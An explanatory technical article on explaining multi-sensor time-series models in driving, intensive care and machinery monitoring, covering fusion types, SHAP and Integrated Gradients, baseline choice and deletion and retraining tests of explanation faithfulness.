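# Explaining sequential multi-sensor models in safety-critical settings

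## What are sequential multi-sensor models, and what should an explanation of one do?

A sequential multi-sensor model is a machine-learning model that turns readings taken over time from several kinds of sensor into one output, such as a warning, a forecast or a plan of movement. Each kind of input, such as camera images or blood pressure, is called a modality, and the step at which the model combines them is called fusion. Most current models of this type are neural networks, and a person cannot find a usable reason for any single output by inspecting their thousands or millions of learned numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. These reasons matter more than usual in driving, intensive care and machine monitoring, because a wrong output can injure someone and a person may have little time to decide whether to trust it.

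### Three examples

Waymo (2024), a driverless-taxi company, described a sixth-generation car with 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units, 6 radars and an array of external microphones. Waymo (2026) has since announced fully autonomous operation with this generation. The sensors compensate for one another's weaknesses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, supplies precise three-dimensional shape, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and keeps working through heavy rain, fog or dust. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates cameras as poor in rain and fog, LiDAR as medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar as high in both. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the company's model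 combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time into a set of objects plus learned numerical features. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies an intensive-care alarm model that estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. Failure here means a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels. The model uses 231 variables, mostly numerical, including vital signs, laboratory values, ventilation settings and treatments. Fewer than 5% of the predictions in the data fall in the 12 hours before a failure.

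A bearing monitor on a pump or a turbine has far fewer inputs, but they are sampled at very different rates. An accelerometer on the housing records vibration thousands of times a second, while a temperature probe may deliver one value a minute. A damaged spot on a bearing ring produces a small knock each time a ball rolls over it, and the knocks repeat in the vibration signal at a rate set by the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed. The temperature tends to rise later, and it also rises with load and on warm days. The model outputs a type of fault or an estimate of the hours left before the bearing fails.

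### The input as a grid

All three inputs fit, more or less, into one table with a row for each time step and a column for each variable. A cell is the value $x_{t,d}$ of variable $d$ at time step $t$, and it is the smallest unit that an explanation can score. One week of Yadav and Subbian's data has 231 variables and 2,016 steps, or 465,696 cells. Because the model makes a new prediction at each step, a method that scores every cell for every prediction could return about 939 million numbers for one patient's week. Roughly half of them would be scores for cells later than the prediction, which the model cannot use by design. The rest are still too many for anyone to read, so someone has to choose what to summarise before an explanation is shown to a person.

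The grid needs a small extension to include images. *T-MoXAI* (Inha, Vali and colleagues, 2026) represents each time step as an image, a row of tabular values and a timestamp. One of its two datasets comes from fertility treatment, where each monitoring visit produces an ultrasound image and clinical values such as hormone levels. Each patient has between two and eight visits at uneven intervals.

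The grid has a value at every time step, but the measurements behind it arrive at different rates. A heart monitor fills its column continuously, while a laboratory may test the blood a few times a day, so designers have to fill the empty cells, often by copying the last value forward. The lactate value listed for 3 p.m. may then date from 6 a.m., and the table doesn't show its age unless someone adds a column for it. Vibration sensors produce far more readings than the grid has time steps, so engineers usually compress each second or minute into a few summary figures. A high score for one cell then points to a window of time and a band of frequencies, but doesn't locate the knock within them.

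The type of output also affects what there is to explain. A class or a forecast is one number, and one can ask which cells raised or lowered it. A planned path is a series of positions, so whoever explains it must first choose a quantity, such as the speed two seconds ahead or the sideways distance from a cyclist, and the explanation may change with that choice.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

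Wei and colleagues describe fusion with three functions: an encoder $E$ that turns data into features, a fusion function $G$ that merges several inputs into one, and a decoder $H$ that turns features into an output. With $D_1,\dots,D_m$ for the data from $m$ sensors and $Z$ for the result, the types of fusion differ only in where $G$ stands:

- early fusion: $Z = H(E(G(D_1,\dots,D_m)))$
- intermediate fusion: $Z = H(G(E(D_1),\dots,E(D_m)))$
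- late fusion: $Z = G(H(E(D_1)),\dots,H(E(D_m)))$

Early fusion merges the raw readings, for example by projecting radar points onto the camera image. It keeps all the detail, but Yeong, Panduru and Walsh (2025), in *Exploring the Unseen*, describe it as vulnerable to small errors in sensor alignment and inflexible when a sensor fails. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and merges the results. Yeong and colleagues say it tolerates a failed sensor better but loses fine detail, and that one sensor's error can still carry through to the final result. Intermediate fusion merges learned features, in driving often on a shared map of the scene from above (a bird's-eye view), and Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used method. It is also vulnerable to missing modalities and to misalignment in space or time, according to *Physical AI* (2026). The textbook *Principles of Robot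 Autonomy* (2026) concludes that no level of fusion is best everywhere. According to *Physical AI*, designers choose by the task, the calibration, the reliability of the measurements and the available computing power, a list that does not include how easily a person can follow the result.

The position of the fusion step $G$ in the model determines how much of each sensor's contribution can be recovered. Suppose a late-fusion car averages two scores for whether a pedestrian is ahead, 0.9 from the camera and 0.3 from the radar. The result is 0.6, of which the camera contributed 0.45 and the radar 0.15. We can calculate these shares even though we don't know why the camera branch produced 0.9.

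Now suppose that the network merges features instead, and that its output is the product of a camera feature (the shape is a person, 1 or 0) and a radar feature (the object is approaching, 1 or 0). When both are 1, the output is 1, and setting either one to 0 removes all of it, so each sensor seems to account for the whole output. If the network instead takes the larger of the two values, as it might when the sensors duplicate each other, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so each seems to account for none of the output. In both cases the output depends on the two inputs together, which is called an interaction, and there is no unique way to divide it into a camera part and a radar part. Any method that reports each sensor's share needs a rule for such cases, and the method's designers have to choose that rule because the data don't determine it.

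A sensor may also contribute nothing. According to *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a paper on fusion for driving, early fusion can end in "modality collapse", where the network learns to ignore the weaker modality. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, report a similar failure in models that answer questions about pictures. These models pick up cues in the question's wording and regularities in the dataset, and depend very little on the picture. The fact that a car has three sensors is therefore not evidence that its planned path depends on all three. Revealing that a model ignores a sensor is one of the more useful things an explanation could do.

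### One prediction or the whole model, afterwards or by design

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as an alarm at 4:10 a.m. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many predictions. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, temperature may hardly affect a bearing monitor's output over a year of data and still account for nearly all of one alarm in August. An engineer who has only the yearly average will look for that fault in the wrong place.

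Explanations also differ in whether they are designed into the model or added afterwards. A post hoc method analyses a finished model from outside or through its gradients. An intrinsically readable model needs no such analysis, because its explanations come straight from its parameters or decision paths. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review of models that infer what people are doing from wearable and other sensors, gives linear classifiers, decision trees and probabilistic graphical models as examples of readable models.

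Hospitals have long used the Modified Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The points themselves serve as the explanation. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), however, the score uses the same thresholds for every patient and cannot represent a trend. A heart rate that has climbed from 70 to 100 in four hours may be more worrying than a steady 100, yet both earn the same points. This example is also difficult for cell-by-cell explanations, because the climb spans several cells and the last cell is 100 for both patients.

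Real systems can combine elements of the two designs. Waymo argues that the decisions of a network that maps pixels directly to steering commands are hard to understand. Its own model produces explicit objects and road elements alongside the learned features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. An engineer can look up whether the cyclist was among the objects, which is useful. But the learned features also feed the decoder, so the objects may not include everything that influenced the trajectory. The checking layer determines whether a trajectory is acceptable but doesn't show why the model proposed it. This is also Waymo's description of its own product, and it includes no test of how well anyone can explain a decision from those objects.

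### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. People tend to judge plausibility while believing they are judging faithfulness.

A deployed alarm shows how the two could differ. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, over about three months and 212 admissions to an intensive-care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the following eight hours.

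An explanation of a low risk score for one of these patients might list a normal lactate value and steady blood pressure first. Any clinician would accept those as reasons for low risk. If the score is actually low because nobody has taken blood since yesterday, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor is reassured because a test is missing. A faithful explanation would list the age of the sample first, which would look odd but be much more useful.

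The falling scores in this story are real, but the explanation is invented. Noori and colleagues found a pattern in logs, and patients whose doctors order few tests may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the model's output. To show that the output depends on the age of the sample, someone would have to change the age and hold the rest of the input fixed.

An explanation can also look wrong to an expert and still accurately show what the model used. For one correctly predicted fertility case, Inha and colleagues produced a heat map whose bright regions lay outside the relevant anatomy in the ultrasound image. They took this as a sign that the model may be using context or image artefacts. In the wheat-yield half of the same study, the heat maps highlighted the crop and avoided soil and shadow, which the researchers considered appropriate. Both judgements compare the heat maps with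 what an expert expects. The researchers tested faithfulness only for the ranking of time steps, so we don't know whether the heat maps in either case show what the model actually relied on. Such gaps in evaluation are common. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research on attention-based models with several inputs from 2020 to early 2024 and found that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic, with no agreed definition of a valid explanation.

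### Who asks, and what they need

An engineer locating a fault wants to know whether it lies in a sensor, in the alignment between sensors or in a pattern that the model learned. Faithfulness to the model matters most for this purpose, and a slow method is acceptable. If the model relied on an image artefact, a messy explanation that shows this is more useful than a tidy one that points to the anatomy. The engineer also needs to examine many cases, because one odd heat map may be a chance result.

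An operator facing an alarm has one case to judge and little time. A nurse must decide whether to go to the bedside, and a plant operator whether to stop the machine. It helps to know whether the alarm is due to a falling pressure, a loose cable, or a drug that staff gave an hour ago. Yadav and Subbian warn against confusing the traces of treatment with real deterioration.

Sometimes, though, the operator needs to know an alarm's track record. In Bern, 16.5% of all BEACON alarms came in the first hour after admission, when the alarm rate was about the same for patients who later went into failure as for those who stayed stable (16.4% against 17.4% per patient-hour). Even a perfect account of which cells triggered such an alarm would not have helped. The team stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians because of this record.

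After an accident, an investigator typically asks a counterfactual question, such as whether the car would have braked if the LiDAR had been clean. To answer it, the investigator needs the exact inputs and the exact version of the model, and can then rerun the model with a changed input. MedLog, the logging protocol that Noori and colleagues built and used in Bern, records both for each prediction and can also store attribution maps and other internal traces. The inputs and version are more valuable than the traces, because an investigator who has them and a working copy of the model can compute a new explanation, but cannot recover a lost input from a stored map.

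### Four families of explanation

Researchers have tried to meet these needs in four main ways. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are its best-known general methods. Attention weights are the shares a transformer, now a very common type of neural network, gives each input element when it combines information from several of them. Kibria and colleagues found that attention weights were the most common basis for explanations in the work they reviewed. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which, for example that bearing wear raises friction and friction raises temperature. A written rationale gives the reasons for a prediction or action in ordinary language. Some driving models, for example, output a sentence along with the planned path.

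## How do SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign credit to sensor readings?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) both compare the model's output for the actual readings with its output for a baseline, a reference input that represents "no information". They then divide the difference among the readings, giving each a positive or negative share. To calculate the shares, SHAP switches readings from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over all possible orders, while IG moves all the readings together in a straight line.

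### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule, with parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. With $n$ cells in total, the share of cell $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

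Here $N$ is the set of all cells, and a coalition $S$ is a set of cells that hold their actual values while the rest hold reference values. The model's output for this mixed grid is $v(S)$. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of cell $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the cells in $S$ come before $i$ when cells are added in random order. The sum is the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

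Suppose a toy driving model outputs $f=0.5\,r_1+r_2c_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are radar readings at two successive time steps and $c_2$ is a camera reading at the second. The actual values are $r_1=1$, $r_2=2$ and $c_2=1$, so $f=2.5$, and the baseline is zero for all three. Adding $r_1$ raises the output by 0.5 regardless of the order in which the readings are added. Adding $r_2$ raises the output by 2 if $c_2$ has already been added and does nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $r_2$'s share is the average, 1. By the same reasoning, $c_2$'s share is also 1, and the three shares add up to 2.5.

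The Shapley rule thus divides an interaction such as $r_2c_2$ by averaging over orders. It divides credit between duplicate sensors the same way when the network takes the larger of their scores. If both scores are 1, whichever sensor comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½ on average.

### KernelSHAP

Three cells have $2^3=8$ coalitions, which one can check by hand. Ten variables over 100 time steps make 1,000 cells and $2^{1000}$ coalitions, or about $10^{301}$, and no computer could run a model that many times. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works from a sample. It draws some coalitions at random, runs the model on the mixed grid for each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which cells were present. The fitted coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. They come out right because the regression gives each coalition the weight

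$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, where the effect of a single cell is easiest to see. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between the baseline output and the actual output.

The regression for 1,000 cells has 1,000 unknown coefficients, so without further assumptions it needs at least about 1,000 coalitions, and many more for stable results. If the analyst replaces missing cells with values from a set of real samples, called the background set, the model must run once for every combination of coalition and sample. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 background samples, explaining one prediction takes 100,000 runs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) limited the size of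 its background sets for this reason.

KernelSHAP's scores also change somewhat from run to run because it samples coalitions at random. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly several sampling methods approach the exact values. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each coalition with its complement was the fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On the dataset with 280 features, it was slower than methods that draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. All the models were ensembles of decision trees, for which exact values are available, so the same ranking may not hold for a neural network whose input has 1,000 correlated cells.

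### Integrated Gradients

A neural network also provides gradients, which take less computation to obtain. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the actual input is not enough, however. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. The same problem would arise for a patient whose risk score has reached its maximum, because no single reading would seem to matter.

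Their solution was to add up the gradients along the whole route from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and the factor in front is the distance that cell $i$ travels. In the toy model, the readings at point $\alpha$ are $r_1=\alpha$, $r_2=2\alpha$ and $c_2=\alpha$. The gradient for $r_1$ is always 0.5 and the distance is 1, so $r_1$ gets 0.5. The gradient for $r_2$ equals the camera reading, $\alpha$, which averages 0.5 along the path, so over a distance of 2, $r_2$ gets 1. The gradient for $c_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so over a distance of 1, $c_2$ also gets 1. IG therefore gives 0.5, 1 and 1, the same shares as the Shapley rule.

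In practice a computer replaces the integral with the average gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m=20$, the toy model's shares are 0.5, 1.05 and 1.05. They add up to 2.6 instead of 2.5, an error of 4%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the actual gap and add steps if the two don't match.

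One gradient calculation returns the derivatives for all 1,000 cells, so IG needs only tens or hundreds of calculations, while KernelSHAP needs many thousands of model runs. However, IG needs access to the model's gradients. KernelSHAP only has to run the model, so it also works on decision trees and on a supplier's closed product.

### Where the two methods part

The Shapley rule and IG agree in the toy model partly by coincidence. They disagree for $f=r^2c$ with $r=c=1$ and a zero baseline. The Shapley rule gives each reading ½, because the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Squaring $r$ makes no difference, because the rule only uses the values of $r$ at 0 and 1. Along IG's path, the gradient for $r$ is $2rc=2\alpha^2$, which averages ⅔, and the gradient for $c$ is $r^2=\alpha^2$, which averages ⅓, so IG gives the radar twice as much credit as the camera.

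In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain that the Shapley rule can be applied to small increments of each reading, with every increment treated as a separate player. As the increments shrink, the result approaches IG. The two methods disagree because SHAP treats a sensor reading as either present or absent, while IG treats it as a quantity that can grow by degrees.

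The gap between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients (IG) can be wider. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The Shapley rule gives each input ½, while IG gives all the credit to the input at 1, because it alone limits the output along the whole path from the baseline. If a car brakes only as hard as the less confident of two sensors allows, an engineer would conclude from the Shapley scores that both sensors contributed equally, and from the IG scores that only the less confident one did. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

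### What the axioms guarantee

Both methods have axioms, which are properties that their attributions must always have. With a fixed baseline they share four:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- Dummy: a cell that the model never uses gets zero.
- Symmetry: two cells that play the same role in the model, with equal values and equal baselines, get equal credit.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two models, each cell's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in the two.

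Lundberg and Lee also require consistency. If a model changes so that a cell's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other cells contain, the cell's score must not fall. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. Fast approximations can lose this property. One example is Deep SHAP, a layer-by-layer method that Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks. Sundararajan and Najmi apply Deep SHAP to the product of three inputs that are all 1, with a zero baseline. The Shapley rule gives each input ⅓. Deep SHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two inputs before multiplying by the third, and a different split if it starts with the last two.

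Papers often justify each method as the only one that meets a list of axioms, and both claims can be right because the lists differ. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, adding "demand monotonicity" to a shared list of axioms singles out the baseline form of the Shapley value, while adding "proportionality" instead singles out IG. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a cell's value never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the cell's attribution. Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to the input values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$ with a zero baseline, IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

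Some of the original uniqueness claims were also wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry is redundant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the first uniqueness claims for IG and provides new sets of axioms that only IG satisfies.

A person cannot always predict a model's behaviour from its SHAP or IG scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and IG, can fail to beat random guessing at such predictions. The proof does not show that these methods always fail. The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly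 on changed inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

We can see this in the toy model by changing the camera's baseline from 0 to 1 and leaving everything else as it was. The camera reading now equals its baseline, so it gets zero credit under either method. The attributions become 0.5, 2 and 0, which still add up to 2.5, and every axiom still holds. But the output would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 if the camera reading dropped to zero, so the score of 0 does not mean that the car doesn't need its camera.

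### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recognition network. For many sensors, though, zero carries a strong signal. A heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest or a loose electrode, and a LiDAR distance of zero means an object is touching the sensor. Even a black image can carry signal, because a car's camera would record one at night or with its lens covered. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on networks that learn physical simulations, similarly notes that zero in a temperature field can mean no heat, but zero permeability in a porous material blocks the flow altogether.

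The meaning of zero can also depend on how someone coded the data. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a linear model's output is 10 lower for men. With a zero baseline, being male gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. The same problem would arise if one engineer coded an open valve as 1 and another coded it as 0.

Zero is still a common baseline. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes it as the typical IG baseline for time series, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* lists an all-zero sample as the default in some software. Zero is sometimes a better choice than it looks, because engineers often rescale each variable so that its training average becomes zero, which makes a zero baseline a mean baseline. Readers therefore need to check whether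 a paper's "zero baseline" is also a mean baseline.

The usual baselines compare a sensor reading with different values. Suppose a bearing monitor adds 0.1 to its fault score for every degree Celsius, and the bearing is at 80 °C. For a linear model like this, SHAP with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both credit the reading with 0.1 times the difference between 80 °C and the baseline temperature.

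| Baseline | Credit for 80 °C | What the reading is compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0 °C) | 8 | a bearing at freezing point | depends on the unit; 0 °F would give about 9.8 |
| Training mean (60 °C) | 2 | an average bearing | an average reading gets no credit |
| Value an hour ago (78 °C) | 0.2 | the same bearing earlier | a long-standing fault gets almost none |
| Samples from data with a mean of 60 °C | 2 on average | a population of bearings | depends on whose data are in the sample |

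All four credits are correct. An operator who wants to know what has just changed needs the past value as the baseline, while an engineer comparing this bearing with the rest of the plant needs the mean or the samples. For an intensive-care alarm, the advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero suggests using a stable patient's readings. The credit would then go to the readings that set this patient apart.

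The mean and the samples give the same result in the table only because the model is linear. Suppose a valve and a pump are always both on (1) or both off (0), equally often, and the model multiplies the two values. The average output over real data is 0.5. The mean input is a half-open valve with a half-running pump, which never occurs, and the model's output for it is 0.25. When both are on, the model outputs 1, so the credit to distribute is 0.5 with the samples and 0.75 with the mean.

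Averaging over real samples, as *ShaTS* (2025) does in a SHAP method for detecting anomalies in industrial sensor data, avoids dependence on a single invented state. The scores still depend on which samples make up this background set. Using healthy machines gives a different comparison from using all machines, and even random variation in the set can matter. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) tested one sample from each of four datasets with ten different background sets, keeping everything else fixed. KernelSHAP's scores for individual cells varied more than those of any other method in the comparison. The test used only four samples, and the paper proposes a rival method that scores groups of cells, but anyone using KernelSHAP could easily repeat the check.

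### Marginal and conditional replacement

Someone who draws replacement values from data has another choice to make. Marginal replacement draws the missing cells without regard to the cells that are present. Conditional replacement draws only values that fit with them. Writing $X$ for a random sample from the data and $\bar S$ for the cells outside the coalition, the two versions of $v(S)$ are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

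Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, but to compute it they assumed that features are independent, which makes the conditional expectations equal to marginal ones. Standard KernelSHAP therefore uses marginal expectations.

Suppose a radar and a camera each report how fast a car is closing on an obstacle, and their readings always agree in the training data. The model outputs the radar's reading. Both sensors now read 10 m/s, which is 6 above the average of 4. Marginal replacement credits all 6 to the radar. Conditional replacement credits 3 to each sensor, because either reading can be inferred from the other. An accident investigator relying on the conditional result would conclude that the camera influenced the car, even though the model never used it.

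Marginal replacement gets this right, but it runs the model on inputs where the radar reads 10 and the camera 2, which never occurred in training. Such off-distribution inputs are common. If an input has 1,000 cells and KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, nearly three in ten coalitions will keep between 100 and 900 actual values and fill the rest from other samples. A heart-rate trace built this way may jump between two patients every few minutes, and a neural network's output for it may mean very little. IG's path has a milder form of the problem. Halfway from a zero baseline, every vital sign is half its real value, and Jang and colleagues warn that such points may never have appeared in the model's training data.

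In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue for marginal Shapley values when an explanation should be true to the model and conditional values when it should be true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index credit, because that index correlates with waist size and other features the model did use. In a second experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by Shapley value and replaced them with their averages one after another, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a third, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

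By that account, marginal replacement is the method to use for finding out what an alarm or a driving model relied on. The loan experiment is weak support, though, because it used a linear model. In such a model, the marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. Unlike linear models, neural networks may also behave badly on unrealistic inputs.

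Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out because, with continuous readings, no other sample is likely to match even one present value exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique in the data, a literal calculation gives all features equal credit, whatever the model does. The analyst must therefore estimate the conditional distribution, for instance by assuming the data are Gaussian (bell-shaped) or by training a second network. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues favour training a second network, but point out that the error is hard to measure because the true distribution is unknown.

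The choice of replacement values also affects tests that check an attribution by deleting cells. *TempShap* (2026) compared a Shapley-type score for single cells with a simpler method that leaves out one cell at a time. The Shapley-type score won 26 of 27 runs when the test filled deleted cells with their average. With the same rankings, it won only 11 of 27 when a Gaussian model predicted the deleted values from the remaining cells. The Gaussian model was poor for one of the three datasets, where its predictions were worse than the average in 22 of 72 checks. Without that dataset, the Shapley-type score won 5 of 18 runs with the Gaussian fill.

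## How is an explanation tested?

Researchers usually can't compare an attribution with a correct answer, because nobody knows which input cells a neural network relied on. Instead, they use indirect tests, most of which change the input, the training data or the model and then check whether the result fits the explanation.

### Deleting the top-ranked cells

If an attribution ranks the cells correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output most. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the top-ranked cell with an uninformative value, such as the variable's average, and reruns the model, then does the same for the second cell, the third and so on. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input and restores the top-ranked cells first.

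Suppose an alarm model gives a patient a risk of 0.8 on the basis of six cells. Replacing the latest blood pressure lowers the risk by 0.4, replacing the lactate value lowers it by 0.2, and replacing the heart rate lowers it by 0.1. The other three cells have no effect. If the attribution ranks the cells correctly, the test gives these results:

| Order of deletion | Start | 1 cell deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | Average of the three |
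|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The random row is necessary because deleting cells in random order also usually lowers the risk, here to 0.45 on average after three deletions. Many researchers also report the degradation score, which is the average gap between the bottom row and the top row, here 0.57. A score near zero means the ranking doesn't separate important cells from unimportant ones, and a negative score means it ranks unimportant cells above important ones.

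Deletion tests can mislead even when the model behaves this simply. If two sensors duplicate each other, deleting one may change nothing, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel as deletions accumulate. A good average result also doesn't show that a particular explanation is reliable. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that attribution order clearly beat random order across 30 forecasting series, but the standard deviation of the deletion results was about as large as their mean. A nurse judging a single alarm may therefore be relying on one of the poor explanations.

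### When a drop measures surprise

Deletion's main flaw is that the masked series is off-distribution. Suppose the alarm model's training data has no blood pressure that jumps to the average for one reading, and the model's output falls to 0.05 whenever any cell is unusual. All three rows of the table would then fall to 0.05 after the first deletion. A tester who plotted only the top row would see a steeper fall than before and conclude that the attribution was excellent, even though the degradation score would be zero.

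Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) show such a case in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. The predicted probability fell from 1 to 0 after two replacements, whichever part of the series they replaced. They compared 23 ways of filling deleted cells, using 12 attribution methods, five types of network and five datasets with one variable each. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the size of the difference between the two deletion orders with how consistently it appears. For one attribution method on one engine-diagnosis network, the score was 0.45 when they filled each gap by repeating the last value before it, and 0.00 when they used a value a hundred times larger than any in the series.

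A realistic filler can also fail. Smoothing the deleted stretch scored, on average, as badly as filling it with absurd values or worse, because smoothing preserves the trends that the models use. The best filler also varied between networks trained on the same heart recordings. Copying the neighbouring stretch worked best for one network, while zero or the average worked best for another. Šimić and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several fillers and giving more weight to those that separate the two deletion orders well.

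Researchers can also measure how unusual the masked series are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares the distribution of masked series with that of the originals, and reports that its method stays closer to the originals than conventional masking does. If the distributions are close, a drop is less likely to be caused by unusual inputs, but this doesn't show that the explanation identified the right cells.

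### Removing cells and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test example and replaces the top-ranked share of each example, say 30%, with an average value. The tester then trains a new model from scratch on the altered data and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Because the new model was trained on data containing the replacement values, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed values carried information.

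In their image experiments, a network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each image cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input. IG and the other two basic methods in the study did no better than a random ranking under ROAR.

Retraining solves one problem, but it tests a different model from the one the attribution explained. Suppose a car's network uses only the camera, although the radar carries the same information. A correct attribution ranks the camera first. If the tester removes the camera data and retrains, the new network can learn to use the radar instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs.

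ROAR scores also depend on the shape of an attribution. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring attribution maps before the test improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. This is probably because ROAR removes pixels in solid patches when the map is blurred. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. ROAR probably has the same weakness on sensor data, since a model can infer a missing minute of heart rate from the minutes around it, but not a missing hour.

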